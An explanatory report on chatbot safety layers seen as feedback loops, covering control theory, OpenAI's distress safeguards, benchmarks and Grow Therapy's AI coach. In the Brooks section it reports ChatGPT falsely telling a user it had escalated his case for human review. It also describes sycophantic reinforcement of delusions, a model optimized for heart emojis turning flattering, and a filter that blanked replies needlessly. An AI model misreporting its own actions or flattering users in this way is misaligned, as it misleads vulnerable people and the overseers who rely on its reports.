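# AI safety layers that adjust to users' measured responses

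## The parts of a feedback loop around a user

A safety layer is a component around a deployed AI model that can detect risk to the user and change what the system does. Some safety layers use only the content of a conversation. A layer could also use the person's response to each action to choose the next one. For example, a chatbot might soften its replies to someone who seems distressed, check whether the distress eases, and bring in a human if it does not. This is a feedback loop, which engineers have studied for about a century in the field of control theory.

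### From a thermostat to a chatbot

The usual teaching example of a feedback loop is a household furnace. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, describes the parts of the loop. The system being controlled is the house, and the quantity being controlled is its temperature. Heat leaks out through the walls and roof, an outside influence that engineers call a disturbance. A sensor in the thermostat measures the temperature, and a decision rule (the controller) compares it with the target the householder has chosen (the set point). When the room is slightly too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and the furnace supplies heat. When the room is slightly warmer than the target, the controller shuts the valve and the room starts to cool. The temperature therefore cycles in a narrow band around the set point.

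A thermostat also contains a simple estimate, since it uses its own reading as the temperature of the whole house. That is usually close enough. But if the thermostat hangs in a living room with a fire burning, the furnace can stay off while someone in the study is cold.

A feedback loop around a person can have the same parts. *Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions* (Hekler, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) uses the app *Just Walk* as its running example. The app suggests a step goal each morning and awards points for reaching it, and a wearable device counts the steps. If the target is 10,000 steps a day and the person walks 6,000, the error is 4,000. The decision rule uses that error and the person's past responses to pick the next goal.

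A chatbot that notices growing distress needs every one of these parts, and some of them become much harder to supply.

| Part | Thermostat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Thing controlled | Temperature of the house | The user state: the condition of the person that matters for the decision, here distress |
| Disturbance | Cold weather, an open door | A quarrel, a bad night, or the chatbot's own last reply |
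| Sensor and signal | Thermometer reading | A recorded measurement of a response: wording, a rating, time spent, a survey answer |
| Estimate | The reading itself | An inference from the signals about how distressed the person is |
| Target | 68°F, say | Distress that falls over the conversation, say |
| Decision rule | Heat on below the target, off above it | A rule that turns the estimate into a choice of reply or other step |
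| Action | Heat | An intervention, from a differently worded reply to a call to a human |

Suppose a user writes about losing a job, and over twenty minutes the messages become shorter and bleaker. The layer estimates that distress is rising, and the decision rule has the chatbot stop offering advice and ask directly how the person is coping. Whatever the person then says, does or feels is the downstream response. The layer can continue with this approach if the answers become a little more open, but bleaker answers are a reason to try a different one.

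### Open and closed loops, negative and positive feedback

An open-loop system acts without using the result of its action, while a closed-loop system uses the measured result to adjust its next action. The textbook uses a simplified cruise control to show the benefit of feedback. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of slope subtracts 5 mph, so the speed at throttle *u* and slope *w* is *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*. An open-loop controller set for 65 mph fixes the throttle at 6.5 degrees, so a 1% hill slows the car to 60 mph.

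A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer. Say it sets the throttle to ten times the gap between the target speed *r* and the actual speed, *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Putting that into the first equation gives *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101. The same hill now costs the car 5/101 of a mile per hour, about 0.05, although the controller has no information about hills at all. (The car also runs about 0.6 mph slow on the flat, which a designer can fix by raising the setting a little.)

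Medicine offers some evidence that adjusting a treatment to a patient's measured responses can matter apart from the treatment itself. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* cites blinded comparisons in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease in which brain stimulation that adjusts to a physiological signal has outperformed stimulation that does not. However, those devices had a usable biomarker, while a chatbot has mostly text to work from.

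A closed feedback loop can amplify a change instead of correcting it. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when the room cools. Positive feedback adds to the change. A public-address system squeals because the microphone picks up the loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again. The terms refer to the direction of the effect, not to whether it is good, since negative feedback can hold a house at 40°F as reliably as at 68°F. A worried user and an agreeable chatbot can also create positive feedback, each making the other's next message more alarmed.

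Adding feedback can also create problems. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook, lists three drawbacks of feedback: it can cause instability if used badly, make the system more complex by tying its parts together, and pass sensor noise into the system's behaviour. For a chatbot, that noise might be a grim joke that the layer mistakes for despair. An open-loop system with no sensor would not have reacted to the joke.

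### Why a content filter is not a closed loop

*FlexGuard* (2026) describes a typical content filter. It takes in a conversation, classifies whether the assistant's message contains unsafe content such as encouragement to violence or self-harm, and gives the message a risk score from 0 to 100. An operator can then block messages that score too high, but the filter does not track what happens to the user afterward.

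Showing a filter more of the conversation does not by itself close the feedback loop. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), several deployed moderation systems already read earlier turns as context. *Beyond Her* (2026), on role-play companion apps, argues for also tracking how risk develops over a conversation, so that a platform can step in for longer when the danger lasts. Tracking risk this way gives a better estimate of the user's state, but the loop closes only when the system also records what its own intervention did and uses that record to adjust the next one.

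Any chatbot's reply depends on the user's last message, so every conversation is already a closed loop in a loose sense. A closed-loop safety layer must also connect the user's response to the earlier intervention and compare the result with a target for the person.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues came close to testing for this in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot recommended help in its first reply in 99.7% of the conversations, but chatbots varied widely in how long they continued after the refusals began. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

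Neither pattern looks much like control. Repeating a referral ten times is close to open-loop behaviour, and dropping it at the first "no thanks" abandons the action without finding out why it failed. A question about what stood in the way of getting help would have supplied the missing measurement, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help included one. The four Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again after a refusal, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, so they were still collecting a signal, however they used it. Nepal and colleagues tested the models directly, without the safety layers that companies such as OpenAI may add to their consumer apps. Their scripted user also never softened or explained a refusal, whereas a real user might.

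*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated at repeatedly hearing about helplines and went to sleep. Yet 60% took a constructive step, such as doing a coping exercise, calling a therapist or talking with a friend. A system that logs only "referral given" would record the same success for the person who called a therapist and the person who gave up. The respondents were recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter and described events from memory, so the percentages may not hold for users at large. Ajmani and colleagues object that many crisis protocols treat a crisis as a classification problem, in which the task is complete once the system detects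 the risk and shows a helpline number, and this objection does not depend on the percentages.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

A chatbot can adjust to its users through two feedback loops. A fast loop changes the system's behaviour towards one user, within a conversation or from one conversation to the next. A slow loop retrains or retunes the model on many users' responses over weeks or months.

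*EmoAgent* (2025) describes a prototype with both. Its safety layer, EmoGuard, has one module that checks for distress or frustration, another that checks for distorted thinking, and a third that suggests where to take the conversation. A manager module condenses their output into guidance for the chatbot's replies. These modules work in real time, for one user. Periodically, a training process revises EmoGuard based on past chats and how well it performed in them.

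Engineers have built machines with two feedback loops for decades. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström draw a regular feedback loop that steers the machine and a second loop that adjusts the controller's parameters. They report that between 1950 and 1970 engineers put adaptive controllers into aircraft with little analysis, and some of the flight tests ended in disaster. The theory that explained when such systems stay stable came later. Unlike the controller of a single aircraft, a chatbot's slow loop pools responses from many users, so a change that most of them like can also be applied to someone it harms.

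The slow loop runs through training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that people would pick the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the reward model because asking people to rate every answer would be too expensive. They can then repeat the cycle with the updated model and new ratings, as *Deep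 Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, and the process is a loop only if they do so. Today this is one part of a longer process that also includes, for example, training on problems with checkable answers.

When hired annotators rate a chatbot's replies, its users are not part of the feedback loop. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that used reactions from users of Meta's chatbot instead. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, which about one message in a thousand does, and then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its tone became bubblier and it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began signing off with "Bye!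 Sending Love!"

A heart is a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of what one cares about. This slow loop plainly worked by that measure, but users may not have been better off. The difference between pleasing users and helping them drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

### Where the comparison with a thermostat breaks

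Hekler and colleagues list four requirements a problem must meet to suit control engineering. The person's condition must change over time, interventions must be able to change it, someone must be able to measure it often over a long period, and there must be a definable state worth aiming for. Distress changes from hour to hour and a chatbot can try many interventions, but measurement and a definable target are harder requirements to meet.

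No instrument measures distress directly, and the signals a system can record mean different things in different people. *PULSE* (2026), on an app for cancer survivors, gives the example of late-night phone use, which is routine for one person and a departure from habit for another. Researchers who apply control methods to walking address this by first learning about each participant. The trial in *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* begins with an experiment on each person and uses the results to build a personal model before a controller adapts the daily goals. A chatbot has no such earlier data about a first-time user who writes at two in the morning.

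Unlike a house heated by a furnace, people also learn and respond to being managed. When *Polite But Boring* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback, a direct style made people feel that their freedom was threatened and left them less inclined to change their behaviour. A polite style did better on both counts, but participants found it dull. Users who notice a chatbot's habits may also work around them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who responded to ChatGPT's sycophancy (unjustified agreement and praise) by rewriting their instructions, skipping the flattering parts or moving to a competitor. An intervention that works in the first week may also wear off, as Hekler and colleagues warn of health apps.

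*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews work from a school of psychology that treats people themselves as control loops, acting to keep what they perceive close to their own goals. If this is right, a chatbot with a safety layer is a controller coupled to another controller, the user, who will resist the layer's adjustments when their goal differs from its target.

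The loop also needs a target. Unlike a householder who sets the temperature of their own home, a company chooses the target for somebody else, and people disagree about what it should be. Nepal and colleagues concede that even in the narrow case where a user refuses a referral, nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

The control textbook repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. On an inspection round, the supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker keeping the reading on target by holding the thermometer under a cold tap. A loop around a chatbot's user therefore raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether anyone can build a loop that reliably brings the user's measured responses to the target and keeps them there. The second is whether such a loop would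 improve the user's wellbeing, meaning how well their life goes over time, not how they feel or rate a reply at the moment.

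## How far deployed chatbot safety systems close the loop

Companies have published a fair amount about how their chatbots detect and respond to distress, but much less about what happens to the user afterward. A closed loop needs that information, so it helps to compare deployed systems by what they observe, what they can do, how fast they act, and whether they measure the user's response to their interventions.

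A deployed chatbot can partly close the loop, since every chatbot takes in the user's next message but might not use it to judge whether its last step worked.

### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs over 300 hours and more than a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks gave them up after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then read the whole conversation with Brooks's permission.

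*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and some hours later that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether an automatic flag existed, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, it sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes. His third attempt was no more successful.

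Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks afterwards, so when he writes that the tooling "repeatedly flags" them, he does not mean that it flagged them during the conversations. OpenAI had developed the classifiers in research with MIT and released them as open source. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Landymore adds that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them.

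OpenAI had built a suitable detector, but there is no sign that it was running on Brooks's conversations. Adler told Nolan that the classifier signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which goes further than the evidence because it suggests that the detector was running and nothing acted on its output. How much the detector would have helped also depends on how often it fires in ordinary chats.

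Brooks wrote plainly in his emails to OpenAI that its product had harmed him, so the company didn't need a classifier to interpret them. But it handled his report like a question about settings. OpenAI had the measurement but no decision rule that used it. The company told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's responses to people in distress.

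### OpenAI's retraining of October 2025

The main improvement was an update to ChatGPT's default model, then GPT-5, which OpenAI deployed on October 3, 2025 (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. OpenAI then retrained the model and measured its replies again. It also began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

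The company reported three kinds of result.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The live-traffic figures are also relative. A 65% fall could mean bad replies went from 10% of such conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI's post does not give the starting rate. The company deliberately chose hard cases for the automated tests, so those percentages do not describe ordinary use. The clinicians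 agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* presents these figures alongside a more general complaint from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. That is a reason to want outside tests, but it does not make the figures wrong, and the improvement appears in all three kinds of measurement.

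This is a slow loop, in which OpenAI measures the model's replies, retrains the model and measures again. It doesn't measure how the replies affect users. Replies that meet a good standard will probably help users, and clinicians' judgement is a decent standard. There is also no obvious reason to think that users fared worse under the new replies. But if some approved way of responding did drive people away, none of these measurements would reveal it.

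OpenAI has since widened its tests, but they still evaluate the AI's responses. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. In September 2026, the company released a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents it as a way to cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

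### Trusted Contact and alerts to parents

Retraining changes what the chatbot writes to everyone. A feature called Trusted Contact can bring another person into one user's crisis, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on May 7, 2026. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. From then on the process runs as follows:

1. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
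2. If it finds some, ChatGPT informs the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in. It contains no chat details.

OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, is narrower in that it mentions only suicide. It also warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be reachable.

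The human review makes the alert more trustworthy because reviewers can screen out false alarms, such as a grim joke or a line from a novel, before an alert goes out. But they check whether the detection was right, not whether the alert helped. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions any follow-up. The user may return to the chat and describe what happened, but OpenAI mentions no component that looks for this.

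The feedback loop may still close outside the software. A friend who receives an alert can phone, hear how the person sounds, and decide whether to drive over. This gives the friend better feedback than a chatbot could get from text. But OpenAI has no way to learn which alerts led to a good conversation and which led to an argument, so it cannot use those outcomes to adjust its alert threshold or the wording of the message. Collecting them would mean asking for more private information about two people, one of whom may not be an OpenAI customer.

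The feature also works only for people who set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026) raises the concern that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*).

ChatGPT has a similar arrangement for teenagers, in which it alerts a parent whose account is linked to theirs. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and announced a separate version of the chatbot, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. The nonprofit Common Sense Media then tested it and found that several protections did not work as advertised, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026). Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents would expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble, and that in testing it behaved much like the previous version. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT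 for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas, and the headline of Chakarian (2026) is *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Failing to send an alert is a more basic fault than failing to follow up on one, because it leaves no response to measure.

### Safety summaries

A user may write that they cannot go on, then start a new chat the next day with a question about medication that would seem harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier risk, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. ChatGPT can then withhold a detail it would normally give or try to calm the situation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm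 and harm to others.

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. Within a single long conversation, training the model to use earlier context improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. The announcement again omits the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution does not seem to have made those replies worse for users.

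The company also had the notes evaluated more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more in a note than in a single reply, since an error in a note can affect every conversation that uses it.

Safety summaries improve the estimate of the user's state, but they do not close the control loop, because OpenAI describes them as a record of earlier risk and does not mention recording what the chatbot tried or how the user responded. The summaries would be a natural place to record this. A single added line, such as "Suggested a helpline on Tuesday; the user had already tried it and hung up after a long wait", would give the chatbot a reason to try something else in the next conversation.

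### What the other companies' apps add

The best comparison across companies is an August 2026 evaluation of 77 model variants by the research organization Transluce. It covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several others, but not from the companion-chatbot company Character.AI. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that the researchers defined with clinical experts.

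Newer models did much better and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models still had some trouble when a request looked like an ordinary task, such as creative writing that might really be about the user's own suicide.

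OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the bare models that developers rent. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the models' own training, and the surrounding layer's most visible addition is a banner, which by itself is open-loop. This result also makes the experiment by Nepal and colleagues, which tested models without the apps' extra layers, more informative about consumer products than it first seemed.

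The comparison would give no credit to a feature like Trusted Contact, because judges who score a conversation cannot see a message sent to a friend or a parent. Meta also has an alert for parents, according to techyes' *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification*, a reposted news item.

### Recognizing a crisis and then doing too little

A system can detect distress, act on it, and still leave out something the person needed. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, ran 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's side. Each conversation had its own checklist of about ten items, such as recognizing the distress or naming a suitable crisis service. Three language models decided by majority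 vote whether the chatbot's last reply met each item. With items weighted by importance, the best model met 88.4% and the median model 71.4%.

The median model passed 98.2% of the items on not moralizing and 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those on de-escalation.

In 36,337 scored conversations, a model met every item about recognizing the crisis, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) it missed at least one item about resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failing conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The other 5.5% offered nothing, which works out to roughly 2% of all the recognized crises. The replies usually lacked something more specific, such as the particular service or safety step that the clinicians had wanted in that situation. Press coverage made the failures sound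 starker. The summary of *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) says that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, which a reader could easily take to mean that one person in three got no referral.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers showed models their own failed reply next to one that met the missing item and asked which was better to send. They also showed the models the item and asked which reply satisfied it. Weighted by importance, 85% of the failures involved items that the model could apply correctly when it saw them but did not treat as making a reply better. In control terms, the models' estimate was often good enough, but their decision rule differed from the clinicians'. Rein and colleagues leave open whose standard is right. Some of the difference may be a matter of taste, because models chose the alternative more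 often when another model had written it.

The tests also found a filter that wrongly responded more to users' agitation than to suicide plans. One model, as served by its provider, returned a blank reply in 7.5% of all conversations, but in 34.2% of those in a category for escalating patterns and only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A benchmark that counts refusals as safe would have scored every blank reply as a success.

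GeekWire reports a similar result from clinicians at the startup Mpathic, who tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The models often recognized distress, but their responses fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Neither finding can show whether a chatbot adapts to a user's responses. DistressBench fixes the user's lines in advance, so the simulated person's next line is the same whatever the chatbot replies, and most of the longer conversations have only three user lines. Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they have more room to cover the items being scored.

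Rein and colleagues separately collected 20 sessions of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one of Google's smaller models fail. All but two sessions contained at least one violation, most often sycophantic engagement. These sessions cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary users, but they are much longer than the three-message scripts.

### A coaching chatbot with a therapist behind it

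Grow Therapy, a US company with a network of more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, comes closer to a closed loop. It offers clients an AI coach to use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations over ten months. Three of the five authors work for the company, and the other two advise or collaborate with it.

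The company decided against having a clinician approve every reply. Scult and colleagues cite research on vigilance in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Their alternative has three layers, the first of which is preparation before launch. Psychologists wrote instructions that keep the coach away from diagnosis, medication and crisis treatment, and the team tested the coach on simulated clients. One simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

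The second layer works during the conversation. A separate language model reads each message from the client while the coaching model prepares its reply. If it detects a mild concern, the coach checks in. For example, the coach might ask a client who describes fights with a partner whether they feel safe at home. If the concern is serious, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, displays the number of the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's own therapist. The therapist can read the conversation and decides whether to restore the client's access.

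The check-in is almost a closed fast loop, because it prompts an answer, the safety model reads that answer, and the next step can depend on it. Pausing the chat cuts off the software's only source of information about the client, so it cannot detect whether the client is relieved, angry or using a different chatbot. The therapist then has to measure the client's response, and one who knows the client is well placed to do so. Scult and colleagues do not report how many pauses or alerts there were, how soon therapists responded, or how the clients were afterwards.

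The third layer is a slow loop. Another language model scores every conversation, and clinicians review a sample weighted towards safety events, low scores and unusually long chats, with some random ones for comparison. Clinicians found conversations to be poor about four times as often when the model had marked them as poor. During these reviews, they noticed that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the team adjusted the thresholds. A later check found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting serious cases.

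The reviewers also found that the coach sided with clients in their quarrels with other people, partly because it remembered the client's version of events over many turns and began to mirror it. The team gave the model less of the past conversation, and its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. OpenAI's safety summaries, by contrast, give ChatGPT more memory. The two changes may be compatible, since a brief factual note about risk differs from a user's long, one-sided account of a quarrel. To get the benefit of the note, designers have to keep such accounts out of it.

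Grow Therapy also measures how clients' language changes during a conversation. By the end, it had become more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, and clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. Before adopting a new version of the coach, the company compares it with the current one on measures that include changes in sentiment and progress towards goals. Clients' responses therefore feed into the slow loop. OpenAI does not describe such a step in its accounts of its distress safeguards.

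The percentages are weak evidence of benefit. A language model inferred the shifts from the text, and there was no comparison group, so some of these people might have felt better after writing in a diary for twenty minutes instead. A hopeful last message is also little evidence of how someone will feel the following week. Grow Therapy is unusually well placed to find out, because many of its clients will be seeing a therapist by then, but the published figures cover only the chat.

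### The systems compared

| System | What it observes | What it can do | How fast | Does it measure the response to its own intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 retraining | The model's replies, in live traffic and tests | Change replies for all users | Weeks or months | No, it measures replies |
| Trusted Contact | Talk of suicide by an enrolled adult | Notify one chosen person after human review | Review within an hour is the aim | No follow-up described |
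| ChatGPT alerts to parents | Signs of acute distress in a linked teen account | Notify a parent | Not stated | No follow-up described; outside testers found the alerts unreliable |
| Safety summaries | Risk in earlier conversations | Make later replies more cautious | The next relevant conversation | Not described |
| Grow Therapy's live monitoring | Every client message | Check in, or pause the chat and alert the therapist | During the conversation | Partly: it reads the answer to a check-in, and the therapist takes over after a pause |
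| Grow Therapy's quality review | Scores for all conversations, clinicians' review of some | Change instructions, thresholds and memory | From one version to the next | Partly: it tracks mood and motivation, but only within the chat |

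## What can be measured and what must be inferred

A safety layer has to infer distress or dependence from the signals it records, and if the inference is wrong, the intervention will be based on that mistake.

### Seven signals and whom they miss

The signals available to a chatbot company arrive at very different speeds, and each one misses some of the people who matter.

| Signal | What it captures | Delay | Who is missing | How it can mislead |
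|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether the user liked a reply | Seconds | Most users, who rarely rate anything | People can like a reply that harms them |
| Continued use | How much the user is engaging | Minutes | Anyone who has left | Enjoyment and compulsion both keep people talking |
| Wording of later messages | Moods, plans and events the user mentions | One message | People who hide or never mention their state | Jokes, fiction and private codes |
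| Return visits | Whether the user comes back | Days or weeks | People who switch accounts or chatbots | A return may be a relapse, and an absence a recovery |
| Survey answers | The user's own account of their state | Minutes to weeks | People who decline or have left | People misjudge themselves or give the answer they think is wanted |
| Wearable and phone data | Sleep, movement, heart rate, phone habits | Minutes to a day | People without a device, or who refuse access | Exercise and panic both raise the heart rate |
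| Reports from other people | Changes that family, friends or clinicians notice | Days to months | People who live alone or conceal their distress | Observers find an innocent explanation |

A written comment contains more than a heart or a thumb, but it can still conflict with other evidence. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations on Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the six authors. They counted one conversation as a safety failure because Ash had calmed a user who wanted to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line. The user left warm feedback, writing that the urge had gone away. Both measurements could be right, since a person can feel better tonight and still need the number next week. (Ash had in fact given this user crisis resources a week earlier, and did so again three days later.)

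Time spent is easy to record, but designers have to choose which aspect of it to watch. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who described themselves as dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day and said their use had increased a lot. The others typically used one several times a week and said their use had increased slightly. Session length did not distinguish the two groups, which suggests that the break reminders OpenAI added to long sessions may be a poor way to find dependent users. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so session length might still be informative on an app like Replika.

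Neither returning nor leaving shows clearly whether a chatbot is good for a user. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots. One person described about a year of dependence, followed by a reply so disturbing that it made them want to stop. If that person left, a company that counts retained users would record a loss. Relapse and recovery were the main theme of 153 posts, so some returning users will be people who were trying to stay away.

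Wording is the most informative of the fast signals, but people control what they write. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not trigger.

Surveys can reach people who would not raise the subject themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot that screened its users for suicide risk. Of 650 users with clinical symptoms, 133 (20.5%) screened positive. Over 30 days, disclosures in conversation and new answers to a depression questionnaire raised the number with at least one alert to 172 (26.5%). A single survey would have missed the other 39, because either they had not disclosed the risk or it had not yet arisen.

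Phones and wearables collect data without asking the user questions, but that data is less direct evidence of the user's state than the user's own answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) summarized weeks of a student's phone activity and asked a language model to guess the student's answer to each item of a loneliness questionnaire. A student who makes few calls might be lonely, but might also be busy with exams or prefer to meet people in person.

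Other people can notice what a user doesn't report. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, people who knew a dependent user described someone pausing in every conversation to look things up with AI. But users can also hide things from family and friends. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she did not share with her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but attributed this to her job search.

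Missing responses are a problem for all seven signals. Suppose a chatbot checks in with 100 distressed users, 40 answer, and 30 of those feel better. The company could report a success rate of 75%, but that leaves out the 60 silent users, who may have calmed down and gone to bed, taken offence, or left for another chatbot. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of them felt better, to 90%, if they all did. Recording silence as a separate outcome at least makes it possible to calculate this range, and following up with a small random sample of the silent users would narrow it.

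### Whether the user state is observable

Control engineers call a system observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs over time and its known inputs. If a sensor logs a car's position every second, the car's speed can be calculated from the distance between readings, so position and speed are both observable. The car's position can't be worked out from a log of speeds alone. If one driver sets off from Leeds and another from York, and both drive in the same way, their speed logs will be identical, so no algorithm could use the logs to tell which car started where.

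Users who send the same messages can be in different situations. Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, each write at one in the morning, "Can't sleep again. Talk to me until I get tired?" Each chats about films for twenty minutes, says thanks and leaves. Ana is a nurse adjusting to night shifts who will see her friends at the weekend. Ben has stopped answering his friends' calls and no longer believes he can fall asleep without the chatbot. If their messages and timing are identical, a safety layer must give them the same estimate of how they are doing, and it will be wrong about at least one of them.

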